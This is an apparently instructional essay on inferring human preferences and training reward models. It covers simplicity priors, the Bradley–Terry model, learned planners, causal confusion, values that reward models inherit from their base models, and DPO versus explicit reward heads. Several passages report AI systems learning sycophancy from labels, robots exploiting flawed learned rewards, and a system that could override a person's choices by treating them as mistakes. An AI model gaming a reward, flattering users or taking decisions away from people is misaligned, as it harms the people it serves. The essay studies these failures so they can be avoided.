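A worst case over all reward functions includes some very strange ones, and a prior is the usual way to discount them. Armstrong and Mindermann test the most general simplicity prior they know of. It uses Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A list of a million dark-chocolate purchases has a low K because a short program can print it, while a list generated by a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits. The prior gives each hypothesis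 a probability proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit of K halves the probability.

The argument has two steps. First, any compatible pair can be turned into the policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. Second, a few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the habit explanation, they set every reward to zero and tell the planner to return the policy. For the explanation on which the person wants whatever they do, they give 1 point to each action in the policy and none to any other, then tell the planner to take the highest reward. Together, the two steps give

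K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where c is the length of the added instructions. Since the inequality covers every compatible pair, the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the true one.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program. To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these conversions never add more than c bits, where c is intuitively small. In most programming languages, finding the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison. But researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so applying the condition requires judgement.

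The same method applies to reversed rewards. Any pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the rewards have the opposite sign and the planner flips them back before using them. Both pairs produce identical behaviour, and they differ in length by at most c bits. A simplicity prior therefore gives little reason to favour a person's true reward function over one that ranks everything in the opposite order.

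A few bits can still matter. If c is 20, the prior could favour the true pair over its mirror image by as much as a million to one, or favour the mirror image by as much. The proof allows both, and the choice of language determines which happens. A language with a built-in command for finding the highest value, but none for the lowest, would favour explanations in which people pursue what they want. Choosing that language would therefore mean assuming that people pursue what they want, and simplicity was meant to make that assumption unnecessary.

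### The step that nobody has proved

These results show that degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible, but not whether the pair that people would judge reasonable is any longer. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, the degenerate ones could be up to c bits longer, and a simplicity prior might choose correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, but they call this a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

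A standard identity from information theory helps to locate the disagreement. Because anyone can compute the policy from the pair, up to a small constant

K(pair) ≈ K(policy) + K(pair, given the shortest program for the policy)

The last term is the number of extra bits needed to pick out the pair once the behaviour is known. If it is 1,000 bits for the reasonable pair and 100 for a degenerate one, the prior odds against the reasonable pair are 2^900 to 1. No observed behaviour would change these odds, because both pairs predict it equally well.

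Armstrong and Mindermann's first argument for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every such effect. This shows that the pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, because it includes all the same purchases. A compact account of memory and attention might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the biases would add no further complexity.

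Their second argument is better because it concerns the extra bits directly. People who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are mistakes. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two judges can know the same behaviour and disagree about which parts are mistakes, their judgements must contain information that the behaviour lacks, such as the judge's culture or how the question was presented.

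The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating preferences from mistakes, without success. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this indicative but not proof. It is weak evidence, since none of those philosophers and economists had anyone's complete policy to work from.

One objection is that similar reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and a starting state, but an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that happens would also explain it. This is a fair reply to the arguments from complexity and failed searches. But explanations that agree on the entire history also agree on every prediction about it, so someone who only wants predictions can use any of them. A preference learner keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so it needs the split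 between them to be right. Physicists also need the right split between laws and starting state when they ask what would have happened under different conditions, but they have found short laws that account for an enormous range of events, while psychologists have found nothing comparable for a person.

Other measures of simplicity do not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one that counts running time as well as program length. The habit explanation is still simple by this measure, since it takes about as long to run as the policy, and the other two are simple if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the habit explanation, whose rewards are all zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the explanation in which the person wants whatever they do. A builder could also require the planner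 and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a new degenerate pair can meet this requirement, for example by treating weekday purchases as habits and weekend purchases as exactly what the person wants.

### Evidence from inside the head and from other people

All of these results treat behaviour as the only evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show what other evidence might add. A player holds a full house and can lose only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the corresponding belief about his cards.

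The process behind the player's decision would distinguish the two explanations. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's manner and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read her algorithm would know which explanation was right, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represented that chance. Brains have no such labels, so anyone examining one must assume what its parts represent, although that assumption may be easier to check than one about values.

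People can judge one another's preferences without reading each other's brains, as those who judged the walks to lunch did, and they often agree. Since the no-free-lunch theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

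A builder could try to get these assumptions from human judges by asking them which of someone's actions were mistakes. This would help, but the judges' answers are also behaviour, so the learner has to assume that the judges say what they think and that their judgement is sound. That is a much smaller assumption than a full theory of human error, and most builders would accept it. It is least secure where the judges' answers depend on their culture or the order of the questions.

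### A comparison is also behaviour

Preference learners for language models ask labellers which answer is better. This doesn't avoid the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour, because clicking on an answer is an action, and the labeller's choices across all possible pairs of answers are a policy. Christiano (2015) makes the same point about speech in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, where the evidence includes what users say as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their theorem for deterministic policies, but the proof also works for choice probabilities, because a planner can return any probability regardless of the reward.

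In these terms, the Bradley–Terry model is a planner, because it turns rewards into choices. Suppose labellers choose the correct answer over the incorrect one 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the correct answer's reward is 2 higher. Under a reversed model, in which labellers tend to choose the answer they value less, it is 2 lower. A third model, in which labellers pick correct answers 88% of the time out of habit, is compatible with any rewards. All three have the same loss on every record, so collecting more records doesn't help the builder choose among them.

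Bradley–Terry is therefore a normative assumption. It assumes that β is positive, so people tend to choose what they prefer. Few builders would dispute this, and it rules out the reversed model. It also assumes, more questionably, that anything that consistently influences choices counts as a preference. In the earlier example of sycophancy, the model turned labellers' slight tendency to choose agreeable answers into a higher reward for agreement. A response model that treated this tendency as an error could fit the same labels and give agreement no reward at all. The labels cannot show which model is right. The theorem that unlimited comparisons determine the reward up to a constant holds only after the builder has chosen a response model.

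### Learning the planner

If some assumptions are unavoidable, a builder might make only a few and learn the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people in small grid worlds. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

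The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and predicted what the person would do. With known rewards, Shah and colleagues trained the planner on 7,000 tasks until it reproduced the person's behaviour. They then froze it and, in 1,000 other tasks, adjusted the rewards until its predictions matched what the person did. Without known rewards, they first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, used it to infer initial rewards, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

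The simulated people included an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and people who were over- or underconfident about how likely their moves were to succeed. Each had one version with random noise and one without. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system could earn by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve simulated people. It also shows how often the learner correctly predicted the actions of the noiseless optimal planner after the researchers rearranged the walls.

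| What the learner assumes or learns | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

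Both methods that learned the planner with a suitable assumption did better on average than either fixed model. Their advantage was largest for some of the noisy discounters. For the naive kind, like Alice at the donut shop, the method that used known rewards scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann assumption.

The last row is close to what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The learner without the near-optimal start predicted the optimal person's actions better than the other learners did, but its inferred rewards were almost useless. A builder who chose among these learners by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the worst inferred rewards. The absolute accuracies matter less than the comparison between learners, because several actions are often equally good.

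Shah and colleagues concluded that their method lost more from approximate planning than it gained from learning people's biases. When they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm that assumed optimality, it scored 98.1% for the person who was optimal, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. This comparison favours the exact algorithm, because its assumption happened to be true of that person. For a Boltzmann-rational person it scored 8.7%, and its average over all twelve simulated people was 71.9%, below both learned planners. The experiment supports learning a planner when the builder has some trustworthy examples of what people want, but it involved no real people.

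Even a learned planner will contain errors. According to a 2025 summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a very broad class of response models, including learned ones, is not guaranteed to be robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about the effects of actions. Either error can change which behaviour the inferred reward favours. Restricting the possible reward functions or accounting for the learner's inductive bias does not substantially change these results.

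### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Christiano argues that better prediction cannot supply the missing assumption. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, finding a reasonable approximation to what the person wants is still an open problem. A perfect model of the person is enough to imitate them, but doing better than they do requires a way to identify which parts of their behaviour to discard as mistakes. Christiano therefore considers modelling human error the main part of the task, and thinks it is probably no easier than modelling human behaviour completely. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

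Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, show how a learner can prefer the wrong explanation even when the data contain evidence against it. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if its details are slightly wrong, it may fall below 99%, and the learner will then prefer the first model. A better test in this case is to offer the person a short cut to the goal, because the first model predicts that they will keep doing the boring work and the second predicts that they will take the short cut.

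Such a test does not settle Steinhardt and Evans's other example, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across many hypothetical situations, but people may still judge from what they know about addiction that he is addicted or in denial. Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to rely on choices people make after careful reflection, on the grounds that these are closer to their real values. This is a plausible normative assumption, but it may not resolve this case, because the smoker may have reflected for years and still choose to smoke.

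In Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, the difficulty appears in a chocolate auction.

Suppose an announcer at a chocolate auction mentions a random number before each sale. One bidder offers $3 for milk chocolate, which the announcer calls "sweet", and $1 for dark, which he calls "sour", and always bids a little more after hearing a high number. The bidder may like milk better. Or they may like dark better, while the word "sweet" adds $2 to their bid and "sour" takes $2 off, either because the words mislead them or because the words change how much they enjoy the chocolate. Each of these three explanations has two versions, because the random number's effect could be a bias or a taste for naming numbers close to the last one heard. All six predict the same bids.

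One possible experiment is to let the bidder choose the announced number. A bidder who likes matching the number should pick a low one and pay less, while one who knows about the bias should pick the amount they would have bid anyway. Armstrong replies that the result would convince only people who already assume that bidders want to keep their money and avoid the bias. A learner without those assumptions can explain the new choice by attributing another taste to the bidder. Armstrong also claims that full rationality will always remain the simpler explanation, but the proofs don't establish this because it depends on the unproved conjecture.

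Assuming more irrationality carries its own risk. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a system models someone as pursuing their reward function badly, it can earn more of that reward by taking decisions away from them. For example, a grocery service that classed every milk bar as an impulse purchase might stop selling them to a customer who sometimes just wanted one. The planner–reward formalism does not represent the customer's right to decide, so a builder who wants the service to respect that right has to add it as a separate assumption.

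## Choosing a base model and training procedure

Ordinary reward-model training has no explicit prior over reward functions, so when several fit the labels equally well, the base model and the training procedure determine which one training produces.

### How training divides the credit

For example, suppose a learner trains on the five comparisons between a correct, longer answer and an incorrect, shorter one. It has one weight for correctness and one for length, both starting at zero, and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In every comparison, the chosen answer has 1 more unit of correctness and d more units of length, so the two weights stay in the ratio 1 to d throughout training. On the sixth pair, where the correct answer (Canberra) is the shorter one, its score lead over the incorrect answer is proportional to 1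 − d². Measuring length in smaller units makes d larger, which increases the weight on length relative to the weight on correctness.

The unit mattered in the same way under weight decay, but this loss has no penalty, so the default comes entirely from starting at zero and following the gradient.

In a reward model, the base model's final internal state, a list of numbers h, takes the place of correctness and length. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out what one training step does if the base model stays fixed and only the scoring head learns. The reward of any other answer changes by

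η · σ(−gap) · ⟨h(other), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

where η is the step size, gap is the chosen answer's current lead, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The other answer gains reward if its internal state resembles the chosen answer's more than the rejected one's. Pretraining has already settled what counts as a resemblance. If the internal state varies a lot with length and only slightly with accuracy, length behaves like a feature measured in small units and takes most of the credit.

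The factor σ(−gap) strengthens this effect. It is 0.5 when the answers tie, 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 0.018 when it leads by 4. Once an easy feature accounts for the labels, training does little to teach the learner a harder one. Research cited in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) finds that neural networks in general also learn simple functions before more complex ones. "Simple" here means easy to compute from what the network already represents. Armstrong and Mindermann instead measured simplicity by program length, but a function with a short program may be very hard for a given network to learn.

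### Features that are easy to extract

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They rewarded the model for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had a certain feature, and a negative one if it didn't. In most training prompts, a second, irrelevant feature was present exactly when the first was, so the model could earn the full reward on those prompts by relying on either feature.

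They measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature by training a classifier on the model's internal states. The measure, called minimum description length, is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels using that classifier. A classifier that becomes accurate after a few examples needs few bits, so a low number means the feature is easy to extract. The last column of the table shows the share of training prompts that had to contain the shortcut without the real feature before the model did well on such prompts.

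| Real feature | Shortcut | Bits for real feature | Bits for shortcut | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt starts with a dash | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| Rating of 6 or more out of 10 | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Prompt starts with a dash | 907 | 171 | 50% |

The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. Without counterexamples, GPT-2 relied on the dash in both cases, which was right in one task and wrong in the other.

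Counterexamples also didn't reliably teach the right rule. They showed the model that the shortcut alone earned no reward, but for most of the harder features it still did poorly on prompts that had the real feature without the shortcut. In the last task, with many counterexamples, it seems to have ignored the real feature and written negative reviews whether or not it was present.

This is an early result on a weak model, and it concerns the assistant's behaviour under a reward that Cruz and colleagues specified. They built on a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found the same tendency in supervised fine-tuning. That study is closer to reward modelling, which is also supervised. Neither study shows how many counterexamples a current reward model would need. That number also depends on the size of the dataset.

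### When the learned reward prefers the wrong behaviour

A learner can develop the same problem without a pretrained base. The robot experiments by Tien and colleagues used small networks with random initial weights, so the defaults came only from the inputs and the training. The researchers call the result causal confusion because the reward model relies on features that correlate with the labels but don't cause them.

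In their hardest task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward model predicted 92.8% of held-out comparisons correctly, yet a robot trained on it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for one trained on the true reward. This points to a fault in the reward model rather than in the reinforcement learning, because the learned reward was higher for the failed behaviour than for the successful one. The same happened in the arm-reaching task, where the robot folded its arm and spun. This behaviour received an average learned reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for reaching properly.

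The weight the model gave to speed explains much of the spinning. Fast movements happened to have slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. A weight of 0.1, for example, adds less than 0.1 to the score at speeds below 1, but adds 5 at a speed of 50. Neither the training data nor the test data, which came from the same source, contained arms spinning that fast.

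Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing among reward models. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data. When Tien and colleagues made the simulated labellers noisy (β = 1), the robots did far worse than with perfect labels, even though test accuracy was at least as high. Larger networks didn't reliably help.

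The reward model's inputs mattered more. In the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when those inputs covered both the food and the spoon. Without information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot spilled the food and still brought the spoon to the patient's mouth. A robot with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99.0% of the time under the true reward, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward. In the scratching task, the inputs contained every measurement needed to detect a scratch, but the reward model failed to combine them. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched.

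*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. Those agents learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct throughout training. In reward confusion, the reward itself is wrong, so an agent that optimises it perfectly will still fail.

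The robot results are old for the field and come from simulations, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it affects language models.

### Values inherited from the base model

A base language model influences more than which features are easy to learn. Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test of about 3,000 comparisons. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers used the reward models to score one-word answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations in the adjective, time frame and request for a short answer.

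The method builds on exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. This is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers. In an earlier study, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but for the question above, the one based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest and the one based on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

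To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. If a model had simply scored certain words highly in any context, it would have ranked them higher both times.

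The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation) were 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups of ranks followed normal distributions with equal spread, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the models overlapped a good deal. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Llama-based model still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33). Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

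A second set of word lists, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, as answers to both the best and the worst thing, which looks more like a general tendency to rank those words highly than a difference in values. But Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than Llama-based models did for the best thing and lower for the worst.

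Comparing published models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the models also differ in other ways, such as size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in the base models themselves. When asked for the best thing, Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words, and Gemma 2 2B to communion words. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so the difference existed before anyone collected preferences.

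They then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions, with identical data and settings. On Skywork, a public dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. Training brought the models closer together. In the Gemma model, "choice" rose in rank and "neighbors" fell, while in the Llama model, "families" rose and "accuracy" fell.

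More training data narrowed the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models. In experiments with subsets of a second dataset, closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, so Skywork alone would not have been enough. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma, still differed from the others at the largest size tested, about 106,000 comparisons.

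The gap was also striking in two reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training loss included a regulariser, an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. The regulariser may also have preserved the base model's values, but this is unproven because no one trained matching models without it.

All of this evidence comes from very short answers. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but a preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on a longer answer, such as an explanation of a tax form. The controlled runs used models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters and low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning might erase more of the base model's preferences. Using larger models seems unlikely to remove the difference,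 since the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" in the base models' own probabilities generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues did not train assistants on the reward models, so they could only infer how much of the difference a user would notice.

The study also compared models with each other, not with people. The results show that at least one base model brings a default that the labels don't support, but not which one. Preference datasets rarely include comparisons between love and freedom, so the labels may contain almost no evidence about which is better. An assistant still has to weigh a user's independence against their relationships when it gives advice about moving abroad or caring for a parent.

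### A scoring head or a probability ratio

A builder also chooses how the model expresses its reward. An explicit reward model has the separate scoring head described earlier. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the assistant on comparisons directly and needs no separate reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is

r(answer) = β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

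Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to the answer, π_ref is the probability the starting model assigns to it, and β is a fixed scale, unrelated to the rationality coefficient. Training uses this reward in the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so it raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

Implicit and explicit reward models generalise differently even when they start from the same base model and use the same data and loss. Razin and colleagues find that implicit models depend more on the particular words in an answer, while explicit models generalise through the base model's internal states. The example below trains an implicit model to prefer "Yes" to "No" until "Yes" leads by 2. It uses β = 1 and trains only the final layer, which turns internal states into word probabilities.

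| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 75.7% | 0.41 |
| Certainly | 35% | 19.5% | −0.59 |
| Never | 5% | 2.8% | −0.59 |
| No | 10% | 2.0% | −1.59 |

Training an implicit reward model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowers the reward for "Certainly", even though it means the same as "Yes", because "Yes" takes probability from every other word. "Certainly" also ties with "Never", and further training on the same comparison would not break the tie. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions, an implicit reward model has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of one-token answers that it never saw in training. An explicit reward model can get such pairs right if the base model represents "Certainly" more like "Yes" than like "No".

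With longer answers, the implicit model can do worse than chance. In one experiment, researchers trained both kinds of model on four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, labelling the agreeing ones as better. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models ranked the agreeing reply higher only about 2% of the time.

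The difference was smaller with realistic data. The next table shows average accuracy for six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations for UltraFeedback, and a different mathematics test for RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
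|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an important exception. After training on chat, implicit models were about 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code. Dependence on particular words doesn't explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues don't determine its cause.

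The researchers did rule out a popular explanation for the implicit models' weaknesses, which is that an implicit reward model is also a text generator and so struggles where writing a correct answer is harder than checking one. They tested this with the task of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model never produced a correct route, but it recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%).

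As in the chat tests, an explicit reward model outscored an implicit one on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences. Skywork's explicit model averaged 64.7, while an implicit model derived from Tulu 3, a DPO-trained assistant, averaged 55.4. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B, but their training data differed, so this is weaker evidence than the matched comparisons.

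### What a builder can choose

Builders have good reason to compare several base models, because the choice affects the reward model's accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same data. Llama 3 was then the usual choice, and half of the 30 highest entries on RewardBench used it. Replacing it with the best model of similar size improved scores by 3% to 14%. General benchmarks can help builders decide which models to try, since many correlated strongly with reward-model accuracy (0.8 or more), but each was poor on its own at identifying the very best base models.

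High accuracy doesn't show which values a reward model inherited from its base model, however. The ten reward models with different leanings towards agency and communion all ranked in RewardBench's top 40. A builder who can afford it should train base models from at least two families on the same comparisons and check where the results disagree. Those disagreements show which questions the labels didn't settle, and labellers can then answer them.

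The builder must also choose which stage of the base model's training to start from. Ahrabian and colleagues found that starting from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned from example answers raised the RewardBench score from 72.9 to 84.2. Starting from versions that had gone through further alignment steps lowered the score by 3% to 5%. These results favour the intermediate version when its developer has released it. Starting from the raw pretrained model would reduce accuracy without removing the inherited values, since the agency–communion difference was already present in that model.

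The evidence supports collecting more comparisons and being cautious with regularisers that keep the model close to its base. These regularisers may protect useful knowledge, so a builder who wants to use one should also train a model without it and compare the two models' preferences. Low-rank fine-tuning takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, but nobody has measured how much of the difference inherited from the base models it preserves. Robot builders can also remove irrelevant inputs or add a useful high-level one. A language model receives the whole answer, so its builder has to deal with unwanted features, such as length, through the data or the loss.

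An explicit scoring head is the better default when the builder plans to use reinforcement learning, because the assistant will drift towards wordings that the labellers never saw. It also produced larger gaps between answers relative to the overall spread of its scores, which earlier work by Razin and others found makes reinforcement learning easier. Generative reward models that score an answer by the probability of a "yes" verdict shared the main advantages of explicit models in the same experiments. DPO is simpler to run because it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its results on mathematics and code are a reason to test it when the system will face subjects that the comparisons don't cover.

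## Working out how much evidence should overturn a default

A builder who chooses a response model, a prior and a base model gives the learner many defaults, and the feedback will contradict some of them. The builder has to decide how much contrary feedback should overturn a default, and which default to give up when several could explain the conflict.

### Counting evidence in odds

Suppose a builder gives an alternative to the default prior odds of 1 to 99, which is a probability of 1%. Each new observation is 3 times as probable under the alternative as under the default. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio each time, so

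odds for the alternative after n observations = (1/99) × 3ⁿ

After four observations, the odds for the alternative are 81 to 99, so the default is still more likely. After five, they are 243 to 99, which gives the alternative a probability of 71%. With a hard default, the odds for the alternative start at zero and remain zero after any number of observations.

The number of observations needed to overturn a default depends only weakly on the prior. With a likelihood ratio of 3 per observation, an alternative that starts at 1% needs 5 observations, and one that starts at one in a million needs 13. The likelihood ratio matters more. If it is 1.05, an alternative that starts at 1% needs 95 observations. If it is 1, as it was for the five comparisons in which the correct answer was also longer, no number is enough. A builder who worries that a soft default is too strong will therefore often gain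 more by collecting comparisons that better distinguish the alternative from the default than by weakening the prior.

Real feedback is mixed, so some choices will count against the alternative even if it is true. If the alternative gives a choice a probability of 75% and the default gives it 25%, the likelihood ratio is 3. Observing that choice multiplies the alternative's odds by 3, and observing the opposite choice divides them by 3. The alternative becomes more probable than the default once the choices in its favour outnumber those against it by five, which takes ten comparisons on average if the alternative is true.

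Even if an alternative is more probable than the default, that may not be enough reason to switch to it. If wrongly dropping the default would do ten times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, the builder should wait until the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of the alternative. In the example, that takes seven observations in a row.

### Recovering from a bad prior

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested how well a learner recovers from different priors. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi and paid them according to its earnings. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. They trained a neural network to estimate, from a person's face and head movements, which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. A learner that didn't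 know which object carried which reward then used these estimates to choose among the six possible rankings of the objects.

Cui and colleagues started the learner from six different priors and ran each one 100 times on randomly drawn reactions. The learner recovered the true ranking from four of the six. The hardest prior to overcome gave 90% probability to the second-best ranking, which puts passengers first but swaps the two penalties. Priors that favoured the exact reverse of the true ranking were easier to overcome.

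The likelihood ratio probably explains this. Cui and colleagues found that people's reactions to the two penalties were hard to tell apart, so each reaction did little to help the learner distinguish the true ranking from the second-best one. Reactions to passengers were more distinctive, and each one was evidence against the reversed ranking. So a default that is nearly right can be harder to displace than one that is completely wrong, although it may also do less harm, because the taxi should look for passengers under either of the top two rankings.

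Cui and colleagues recommend starting with a uniform prior unless another is justified. This is easy to apply to six rankings but harder when rewards vary continuously. A prior that is uniform over the weight on length is not uniform over the logarithm of that weight, so the builder still has to choose a scale.

The test also used recordings of a taxi with a fixed way of driving. A live learner acts on its current beliefs, which affects the evidence it gets. For example, a taxi that already avoids both roadblocks and parked cars will rarely get feedback on hitting them.

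### Keeping the part of a prior that has earned its place

A uniform prior discards what earlier feedback established. The learner can instead decide separately for each feature how much of the old estimate to keep. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They always keep the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

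*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) represents attention by giving each feature its own β. The probability of a demonstration depends on β times the feature's reward weight. This product is zero whether the person doesn't care about the feature (the weight is zero) or wasn't paying attention to it (β is zero), so the two explanations have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. A learner with a single β for all features can't represent inattention to just one, so it treats the variation as evidence that the laptop is unimportant.

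The method looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot then names those features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. If the person now keeps the cup away from the laptop, the earlier variation came from inattention. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, making these targeted requests recovered the reward better than making random requests or passively collecting more demonstrations.

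*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, uses the diagnosis to build a prior for pairwise comparisons. The prior keeps the estimates for features the person taught well, is flat for those they taught poorly, and is concentrated near zero for features a language model labels irrelevant to the task. The robot then chooses the comparisons expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. The standard approach starts from everything inferred from the demonstrations, including the mistakes, and uses its first few questions to correct them. In simulation, the new prior did up to 30.8% better than this baseline when the robot could ask only a few questions.

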